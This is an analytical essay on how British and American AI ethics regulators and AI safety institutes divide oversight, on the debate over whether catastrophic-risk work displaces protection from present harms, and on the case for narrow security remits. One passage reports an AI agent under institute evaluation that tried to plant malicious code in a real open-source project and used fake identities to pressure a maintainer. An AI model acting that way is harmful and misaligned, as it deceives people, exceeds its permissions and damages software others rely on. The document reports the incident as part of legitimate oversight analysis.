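# Tensions and synergies between AI ethics regulators and AI safety institutes

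## Two kinds of public body that oversee AI

Governments oversee artificial intelligence through two kinds of public body. An ethics regulator is a public authority with legal powers over discrimination, privacy, consumer protection or other rights, which it applies to AI as to anything else. It deals mostly with present harms, those that AI systems already cause, such as discriminatory decisions, intrusive surveillance and wrongful refusals of benefits. A safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models for severe risks, usually without the power to make rules or impose penalties. It deals mostly with catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as from biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

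The same AI model can concern both ethics regulators and safety institutes. Suppose a British employer uses a large language model to rank job applicants, and the model tends to place women below men with similar records. Another user can use the same model to find the weak points in a company's network and break in.

### Ethics regulators

Two British regulators have an interest in the ranking. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Their authority comes from Acts of Parliament that cover a subject rather than a particular technology. A government witness told Parliament that liability under these laws is the same whether an organisation uses AI, linear regression or some other statistical method. The employer is therefore responsible for the model's ranking much as it would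 be for a human recruiter's.

The EHRC examines a practice and its results, such as who applied, where the system placed them and who got an interview. A system that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without justification, even if nobody intended that outcome. This legal theory is known as disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in British law. An investigator would usually start by comparing how often the system selects members of each group. Most of the evidence doesn't exist until the employer has used the system on real people.

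The regulators cannot give or refuse approval for a new AI product before that point. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, and William Malcolm of the ICO both confirmed this when asked by a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights during its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Malcolm added that organisations must consult the ICO about higher-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO has no veto.

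Once the tool is in use, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can open an inquiry or an investigation. An inquiry covers a whole subject, such as ranking software in retail. The EHRC doesn't need to suspect anyone of a breach to open one, but it must publish terms of reference at the start and a report at the end. Under the *Equality Act 2006*, it can investigate an employer only if it suspects that the employer may have broken the law. In both cases it can serve a notice on any person for information, documents or oral evidence, according to the *Equality Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, so the firm that sold the ranking tool could receive one as well as the employer. The Act also lets the EHRC proceed without knowing of anyone who has suffered, which matters in hiring because a rejected applicant rarely learns how the software ranked the other 3,999 applicants.

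If the investigation goes against the employer, the EHRC sends it a draft report and gives it at least 28 days to reply. The EHRC can then issue an "unlawful act notice", which names the breach and can require an action plan to prevent a repeat. The employer has six weeks to appeal. For five years after the plan takes effect, the EHRC can ask a court to enforce it, and an employer who disobeys the court without reasonable excuse commits an offence and faces a fine. The EHRC can also act more quickly by accepting a binding promise in place of an investigation, or by seeking an injunction where it thinks a breach is likely.

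The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can also back an individual's case, one of the court powers listed in its *Commission powers*. It backed an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the driver could not have afforded the case alone.

The ICO examines different aspects of the same ranking, namely what the employer does with applicants' personal data and whether a human takes any real part in the decision. Data protection law requires extra safeguards for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely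 automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires, and it told employers to inform candidates better and monitor more for bias.

Those employers had all talked to the ICO voluntarily. A regulator often starts by asking for cooperation, as a safety institute does, but unlike the institute it can use legal powers if a company refuses. Malcolm told the committee that new legislation would soon let the ICO compel witnesses and require an outside technical report at the company's expense.

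### Safety institutes

Neither regulator would check whether the ranking model can hack into a bank. In Britain that is the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, so it has no statutory powers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that the new body was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

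The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI systems before and after their release, regardless of how an employer might later use them. It examines how much they can assist a cyberattack, how well their safeguards prevent misuse and how people could keep control of a system that does not behave as intended. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test a model's hacking ability, for example, testers might give it increasingly long tasks in a computer environment and record which ones it completes without help. In 2026, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could complete alone had been doubling every few months. In April 2026, it evaluated Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and showed that the model could exploit security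 weaknesses, the British technology secretary told reporters (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

Testers often reduce a model's safeguards and give it tools and internet access, because ordinary conditions can hide its capabilities. This creates its own risk. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which an AI agent under evaluation at AISI tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. AISI staff had given the agent live internet access and were not actively monitoring it. They found the behaviour themselves and disclosed it.

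This work depends on companies agreeing to give AISI access to unreleased models, and AISI cannot demand what they withhold. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that likewise provides for a "voluntary" government preview of certain models before release. Wählisch sees a bargaining problem in voluntary access, because an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to its next model, while the company can cite the government's testing in its own publications without disclosing what the testers found.

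AISI can report its findings to the developer, ministers and allied governments, and can publish them, but it cannot order a fix or delay a release. An ethics regulator can take an employer to court, though usually only after somebody has lost a job opportunity.

In a combined timeline, AISI finds in March that the unreleased model can break into a corporate network. The developer adds a filter that blocks such requests and releases the model in May. In September the employer starts ranking applicants with it, and by the following spring anyone who checked its records would see that women fare worse. AISI's cyber tests could not have revealed this, since they involved no job applications, and the filter does not change how the model ranks women. When the EHRC eventually makes the employer change or drop the tool, an attacker who has found a way around the filter can still use the model.

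### How safety institutes came about

Equality and data protection law, and the bodies that enforce it, already existed when employers began to buy ranking software. The EHRC opened in October 2007 and replaced three older commissions, for sex, race and disability, according to Access to Law's *Equality and Human Rights Commission*. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, and Britain keeps its own version.

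Safety institutes date from 2023. The British government set up a taskforce on the largest AI models that April, hosted the first major international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November, and turned the taskforce into the first government-backed safety institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025. Australia, India and Kenya also have institutes, and Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one.

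In November 2024, several of these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is not a member.

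The network focuses on methods for evaluating AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the network's first guidance document, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul. The document covers topics such as how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable and draw out a model's best performance. Members also bring national aims to the network. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American centre, promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

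### Two loose labels

"Ethics" and "safety" describe these bodies only roughly. The EHRC and the ICO enforce statutes and rarely call this work ethics. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is an ethics regulator by the definition above, but one of the main laws it applies to AI is the Online Safety Act. When ministers founded AISI in 2023, they included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination in its early testing priorities, along with weapons and loss of control.

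Some bodies both test AI models and regulate them. One is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Germany is still debating where its new institute should fall between the two kinds of body. Wählisch reports that Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to study threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty and to stay out of regulation, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing.

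Philosophers have disputed the meaning of "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A study of bias in hiring would then count as much as a study of bioweapons. They find that many people in the field use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophes from future systems, and they think the choice of definition has practical effects because it determines whom governments treat as experts. Their argument is about a field of research, however, and a government could accept it in full and still assign bias and bioweapons to separate agencies.

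### What can go wrong when the work is divided

Any division of work among public bodies can fail in three ways. It can leave a gap, where nobody is responsible for dealing with a harm. It can produce duplication, where several bodies do the same job. Or it can produce conflicting demands, where a company cannot satisfy one body without displeasing another.

Sources disagree about whether British regulation of AI has gaps. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch AI, and none has AI as its sole subject, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the parliamentary committee that the only gaps he could think of between the three regulators present were some "edge cases" such as chatbots. He later said that he knew of no British body with power over misinformation that is harmful to adults but legal.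 Parliament had left that gap deliberately. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more pessimistic in its final report, also called *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It said that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI and that some people harmed by AI will get no redress.

The hiring example shows two possible gaps. According to Computer Weekly, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the committee's inquiry that employment and recruitment have no regulator. This seems too strong if it means that nobody can act, since the EHRC and the ICO can both act against employers. It is fairer as a point about harms outside the two bodies' remits. For example, the EHRC could do little about a tool that rejects good candidates from every group at the same rate, though the data protection safeguards would still apply. The second gap is between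 testing and enforcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in a report that AISI is technically excellent but depends on voluntary cooperation and is disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). If the developer had ignored AISI's finding in March, AISI could not have stopped the release in May.

Duplication is easier to see among the regulators than between them and AISI. When a committee member asked which of the three was best placed to deal with biased training data, the EHRC and the ICO each described their own powers, and neither said which body should lead. An employer could have to explain the same ranking tool to both. That costs money, although a second review sometimes catches problems the first one missed.

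Conflicting demands can arise even when every public body does its job properly. Data protection law requires the employer to collect no more personal data than it needs, but the employer has to know which applicants are Black to find out whether the tool disadvantages them. Malcolm acknowledged the tension: "the more you minimise the data, the more bias you create." Security and privacy could conflict in a similar way if an institute advised a developer to keep records of users' requests in order to spot attackers and the ICO wanted those records deleted.

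Crowding out occurs when one agenda's growth causes the other to receive less money, fewer staff or less attention than it otherwise would. This problem is separate from how tasks are divided, and could occur even if that division were perfect. A finance ministry may pay for a new institute with funds that would have gone to a regulator. An engineer who designs cyber evaluations might otherwise have spent the year analysing hiring software. Ministers, journalists and voters who worry about rogue AI may care less about rejected job applicants, or the other way round. Crowding out is hard to prove because it depends on what the other agenda would otherwise have received. A regulator whose budget falls while an institute's rises may have lost the money to something else, and one whose budget is rising may still be getting less than it would have if the institute did not exist.

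## The case that attention to catastrophe displaces protection from present harms

Some researchers and campaigners who work on present harms believe that governments that fear a catastrophe are already diverting attention and money to disasters that may never come, leaving the people whom AI harms today unprotected. Versions of this view come from the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies; the Ada Lovelace Institute in London; Data & Society in New York; and researchers such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender.

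Critics who make this case mix two claims. The strong claim is that safety work causes the neglect of present harms. The weak claim is that governments put safety work first while the neglect continues, whatever its cause. If the strong claim is true, shrinking a safety institute should help a woman whom ranking software has moved down an employer's list of applicants. If only the weak claim is true, even closing the institute would not help her.

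### Origins in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, who had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had backed a letter from a "longtermist" organisation (quoted in Axbom 2023). Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions.

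In May 2023, AI researchers and company heads signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. According to Goudarzi (2023), Bender responded that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices". She listed data theft, wasteful energy use and the spread of biases among those practices.

In autumn 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations, including AI Now, Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes its main passages. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to address the treatment of workers fired by algorithms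 and borrowers judged by their postcodes.

The organisers had already said that their agenda was not meant to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but that they thought existing international processes and national governments could deal with those problems better. This division of labour is sensible if national governments do deal with them, but the signatories doubted that they did.

Twelve of the organisations and individuals admitted to the summit issued the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) on its first day. They asked for regulation of "the full range of risks", starting with proper enforcement of existing law. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute signed it, but so did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. In the summary in its own *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute draws a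 sharper contrast than the joint text does, asking governments to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models".

On the second day, Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, told ministers and company heads that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices" in the room. She also asked "safety for whom" and warned that the companies' voluntary promises to allow testing would stay fragile until lawmakers made them binding (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

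### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the limits on ministers' time and on the number of bills a parliament can pass. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, adds that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole public can end up focusing on the same issue.

Catastrophic risk then gets more attention than present harms because it suits people who already have power. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, argue that talk of superintelligence costs a developer nothing in the near term. If AI stays controllable, the profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. A successful discrimination claim, by contrast, costs money this year. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) adds that talk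 of extinction helps companies recruit staff and attract investors by implying that their products will be extremely powerful.

Gebru still held this view in October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said company heads market their systems as "all-knowing" instead of discussing their faults, and lobby to regulate themselves so that they won't be liable under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A month later she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that AI data centres do severe environmental damage and aren't really necessary.

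Officials have their own reasons to focus on catastrophic risks over present harms. Almost everyone wants to prevent human extinction, so a minister who works on preventing it makes few enemies and can hope for a technical solution. The same minister has to take sides between taxpayers and claimants when deciding how many errors a benefits system may make. Security work also gives officials a reason to hold discussions in private, mostly with companies and defence agencies.

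The people harmed by present AI systems have little power to object. Amnesty International UK said at the time of the summit that governments often present AI as a technical fix when it is a way to cut costs at the expense of marginalised people. A claimant who has lost her income to a faulty fraud score is unlikely to have a lobbyist, and may not know that software was involved. Proponents of this view conclude that a state that builds a safety institute first will continue to neglect people like her.

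Loi and colleagues think that longtermist reasoning keeps governments from correcting this imbalance even when they notice it, because it multiplies small probabilities by very large future populations. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The grant then saves a million lives on average, which no programme for people wrongly refused benefits could match. Loi and colleagues object that the probability is a guess presented as a measurement, and that rights cannot be traded off in this way. They also think longtermists overlook a route to disaster in which rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against large threats.

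These objections are strong against a philanthropist who reasons this way, but much weaker against the AI Security Institute (AISI), which can justify testing whether a model can break into a bank without appealing to the interests of a trillion future people. The word "speculative" has also become less accurate, since by 2026 AISI was measuring hacking abilities that released models already had.

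Brian Chen of Data & Society was concerned with remedies rather than money. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) borrows a case from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless white violence. Reform then came to mean better-run police forces, and violence that the law allowed became harder to object to. Chen feared that "safe AI" would likewise leave campaigners with audits and risk assessments, but no way to challenge constant surveillance or the decline of workers' power. His argument would apply even to a well-funded ethics regulator if it only conducted audits.

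### The renaming of AISI

When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, the technology department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute agreed that national security was an essential duty of government but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from AISI's scope. Birtwistle could not tell whether they still had a plan to address it.

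The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected what the institute had always done, and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's 2023 promise, quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

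Birtwistle's complaint does not fit the displacement argument well. He wanted a safety institute to keep working on bias, which makes sense only if such an institute can help with present harms.

AI Now's response, by its chief AI scientist Khlaaf (2025), discussed AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and did not mention bias. She welcomed signs that AISI might examine military uses of frontier models, but feared that superficial testing would lead to models being declared fit for use too early. She asked for stricter evaluation, free of industry partnerships. In November 2026 she was still distinguishing real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. She objects to particular predictions and to weak testing, and wants more safety evaluation.

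### Who makes which claim

| Statement | What the speaker blames | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bender, May 2023 | Developers who use a monster story as a distraction | Strong |
| Open letter to Sunak, October 2023 | A summit with a narrow agenda and guest list | Weak |
| Communique, November 2023 | Governments that fail to enforce or update the law | Weak |
| Kak, November 2023 | Slow regulators and the power of a few companies | Weak |
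| Chen, November 2023 | A "safety" label that could narrow the remedies on offer | Strong, as a prediction |
| Birtwistle, February 2025 | Ministers who dropped bias from AISI's work | Weak |
| Khlaaf, February 2025 | Superficial testing of AI for military use | Neither |
| Loi and colleagues, September 2025 | Longtermist reasoning that redirects attention and resources | Strong |
| Gebru, October 2026 | Companies that use talk of superintelligence to escape the law | Strong |

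People who addressed governments directly, in letters and at the summit, mostly made the weak claim. Those who make the strong claim disagree about the cause, and none of them mainly blames safety institutes. Gebru objects that companies want to police themselves. Testing by a government body differs from self-policing, but only slightly in AISI's case, because AISI relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

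Loi and colleagues come closest to offering evidence of displacement. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, ran a fellowship that placed an adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about catastrophe had access to power, but not that anyone lost a protection as a result. To show that, Loi and colleagues would need to name a bill or a budget that would otherwise have gone through.

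### Neglect that began before the institutes

The timing is a serious problem for the strong claim, because AISI cannot have caused failures that predate it. When it opened in November 2023, the communique's signatories were already describing "a decade's worth of evidence" of harm and protections that were "long overdue". Kak blamed the growth of corporate power on "the delayed action of regulators". Amnesty pointed to people still waiting for justice four years after a benefits scandal.

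Attention to catastrophe could still have prolonged the weakness of the Equality and Human Rights Commission. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made politicians unusually interested in AI, and those in Britain might have used that interest to give the Commission more staff or new powers. Instead, they founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI). This version of the strong claim about displacement is more plausible, but it is also harder to test, because it depends on what politicians would otherwise have done.

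Another reply is that the same politicians often cut both agendas. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, then took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names. If safety had been taking attention from fairness, work on bias should have benefited when safety lost favour. Instead, Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told The Independent that the British change was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". A government that cares mainly about growth and national security would downgrade both. The episode is an imperfect test, however, because AISI gained a team on criminal misuse at the same time, so part of its agenda was growing while bias dropped out.

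Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the displacement argument into premises and look for evidence for each. They answer the premise that talk of extinction drives investment in AI by arguing that ChatGPT probably caused both. Against the premise that such talk leads politicians to legislate for the future, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite figures showing that searches for AI ethics held steady or rose. They find the argument "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs may exist.

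Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. The larger weakness is that most of their evidence shows only that attention to present harms did not fall. That attention might have risen faster without the talk of catastrophe.

### Evidence that would decide it

The simplest confirmation would be a document showing, for example, that a finance ministry refused a regulator's request because the money had gone to a safety institute. Governments seldom publish such documents, so a researcher would probably have to compare countries. The researcher could count the staff that ethics regulators assign to AI, and the investigations they open, before and after a government founds an institute. Germany decided to create an institute only in 2026, so it could serve as a comparison for Britain in the years before then.

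The strong claim would gain support if British regulators kept pace with German ones until 2023 and then fell behind, and would lose some if both followed the same path. The comparison would be rough because Britain and Germany differ in many other ways, including their budget pressures and data protection reforms, and a single pair of countries would be weak evidence.

Attention is easier to measure, for example by counting parliamentary questions. If members of parliament ask more about both discrimination and catastrophe in the same months, general interest in AI probably explains both increases. If questions about discrimination fall while the total stays level, that would look more like displacement. The weak claim requires only evidence that ministers gave safety work priority and that people with a good case against an employer or a benefits office still can't get a remedy.

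## The case for safety institutes with a narrow security remit

A person can accept that governments neglect present harms and still think that a safety institute is the wrong body to fix this. On this view, an institute that tests whether a model can hack a bank should stick to such tests, and other bodies should deal with how the model ranks job applicants. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the fullest account of why an institute might benefit from these limits, based on the British, American and Japanese institutes.

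### Reasons to keep the remit narrow

Testing a frontier model takes rare skills. Araujo and colleagues note that the British and American institutes recruited some of the most influential researchers in the field, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and think the institutes' technical focus may have helped attract them. They also argue that an institute keeps up with a fast-changing field more easily if it is small and free of complicated procedures. Agencies that distribute welfare or decide budgets need those procedures so that the public can see they act fairly. Specialists in cyberattacks are also unlikely to know much employment law, so Araujo and colleagues would leave AI's effects in each sector to the agencies that already oversee that sector.

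This is good evidence that a small technical body can hire well, but weaker evidence that it has to ignore bias to do so. The British institute did its early hiring while its official priorities still included biased outputs and discrimination.

Secrecy is another reason. To judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes to see when governments do the checking themselves. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, the checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly harmed. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security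 of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. The paper concludes that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings.

However, their study compares public auditors with private ones, not narrow remits with broad ones. It describes how the nine regimes divide the work but doesn't measure how well they perform. It supports a narrow remit only if we assume that intelligence agencies would share less with an institute that also investigated employers and consulted campaign groups. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

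Developers may also be more willing to share unreleased models with an institute that can't punish them. A tester looking for hacking abilities might notice that a model marks down women's CVs. If the institute also enforced discrimination law, that observation could lead to an investigation, and the developer's lawyers might advise against giving access next time. Araujo and colleagues think that leaving regulation to other agencies puts institutes in a better position to work with companies. But they also suggest that companies cooperated partly because they expected stronger enforcement if they refused.

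*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that rules on how evaluators handle confidential information may make companies more comfortable with broad access. A government could apply such rules to an institute with any remit, so a narrow remit is not the only way to reassure developers. The same paper warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or become close to its staff, and a narrow remit does not address this risk.

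A narrow security remit would help a safety institute stay politically neutral. Almost nobody defends giving terrorists technical help, but citizens and parties disagree about what counts as discrimination and what a government should do about it. An institute that publishes on both security and bias could lose its cyber budget because of an argument about its bias reports. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that some people had come to use "AI safety" for matters such as emotional harm, which it called "a highly partisan issue".

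Finally, bodies that respond to complaints tend to neglect harms that are rare but vast. For example, an attack that had a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year and would kill 100,000 people would have an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year, but there would be a 90 per cent chance of five years passing without a victim. A regulator that planned its work by counting complaints would assign nobody to the attack, while thousands of rejected applicants could write in every month.

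British regulators are somewhat less passive, since the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can open an inquiry without a complaint. Security work could still be short of staff in a combined body, because cases with named victims and court deadlines would usually take priority. This is perhaps the best argument for separation, although a protected budget for a security team inside a larger agency might work as well.

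### The British version: bias matters, but other bodies handle it

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained why he had renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He listed partners AISI would work with, including the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. His written statement of the same day, titled AI Security Institute, added that the work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier developers. Kyle therefore used at least two of the arguments above, those about secret information and developers' trust.

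The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, supported work on security but thought the new scope left out accidents. Every example in the first announcement had a clear perpetrator, such as a fraudster or a hacker. The group compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is. Kyle partly answered this objection in a letter ten days later, writing that risks may also come "from the models themselves". But if a model fails in an electricity grid without anyone misusing it, the failure is still hard to classify as a "security" problem.

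Kyle wrote that his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which covers ways for organisations to check their own AI systems.

DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes a grant competition that paid just over £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle named it. With only weeks left to run, it could not take over a permanent task. It was also small next to AISI, whose funding Araujo and colleagues put at £100 million until 2030, although that figure covers a whole institute rather than a single grant scheme.

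One of the four projects also complicates the division of labour. Coefficient Systems, a British firm, wrote eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, changed only the names, and had each of several language models rank them 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a post in human resources and men for a post as a senior software engineer. Because the experiment needed no employer or real applicants, a tester could also run it on an unreleased model, to which AISI often has access and the regulators usually do not. The test would not show how a particular employer's system treats women, but it would give an early warning of bias, which nobody is responsible for providing under the present division of labour.

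A better defence of the British version would rely on the EHRC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), neither of which Kyle's letter mentions. Both have legal powers that AISI lacks, and both supported the challenge. This defence holds only if they have the money and technical staff to use those powers on AI, but MPs have since heard that a lack of resources is the main obstacle.

Kyle's appeal to public expectations is also open to dispute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that inaction on bias could turn public opinion against AI and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

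### The American version: fairness work as "ideological bias"

The Trump administration went further and questioned whether much fairness work should happen at all. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (January 2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which it presented as a condition of keeping America's lead in AI.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gives a fuller argument, centred on free speech. If officials advise developers on how to reduce misinformation or promote diversity, they influence which opinions appear in a model's answers to millions of people. The plan therefore told the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI Risk Management Framework, its voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

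The administration's other concern is accuracy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order issued the same month, allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In its best example, a developer's attempt at fairness did produce false output, as the model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them.

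Critics sometimes overlook a limit in the order, which says officials should be slow to regulate how models work when companies sell them to private buyers, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Companies can still sell these buyers a model of any political character. At the signing, however, Trump urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

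Researchers reply that much fairness work is measurement. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes a study in which she and colleagues at Berkeley gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Replies to varieties other than standard American and British English showed 9 per cent lower comprehension, 25 per cent more demeaning content and 15 per cent more condescension. In another study, she and colleagues asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Women appeared in 16 per cent of the images, although they make up 43.9 per cent of American financial analysts.

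The second result is awkward for the administration because the biased pictures are also inaccurate. Correcting them would bring the model closer to the facts, as the order's truth-seeking principle seems to require. Similarly, a benefits chatbot works less well if it misunderstands speakers of African American English. A government that wants truthful models therefore has a reason to measure both kinds of error.

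But measurement can't settle every dispute about fairness. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, a perfectly accurate tool will select exactly those 80 people. It satisfies "equal opportunity", which requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance, but fails "statistical parity", which requires the tool to select the same share of each group. To select 40 of each, the employer would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Choosing between these standards is a moral and political decision. DSIT's report accepts that organisations must define a fair outcome before they can test for one, and warns that some corrections could break British equality law.

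The administration therefore has a point about some remedies, but its label also covers the measurements. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms to discriminate. In Britain, Kyle named somebody else to deal with bias, however inadequately, while the American plan removed DEI from the standards agency's guidance without giving the subject to another body.

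### Whether a narrow remit keeps politics out

A narrower remit did not protect the American centre from political pressure after it gave up fairness work in 2025. The White House removed a new director in 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. By November 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

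Neither episode was about fairness. Security testing also attracts political interest, because a finding that a model is dangerous can cost its developer a lot of money and embarrass a government that has promised light regulation. The centre's new tasks also had political content. The Action Plan told it to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which requires a judgement about slant much like those that critics of fairness work object to.

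The narrow remit still seems to have won the centre some support in the governing party, though not independence. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its findings again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the centre had also published on racial bias, members of the president's party might not have defended it, and the administration might have closed it.

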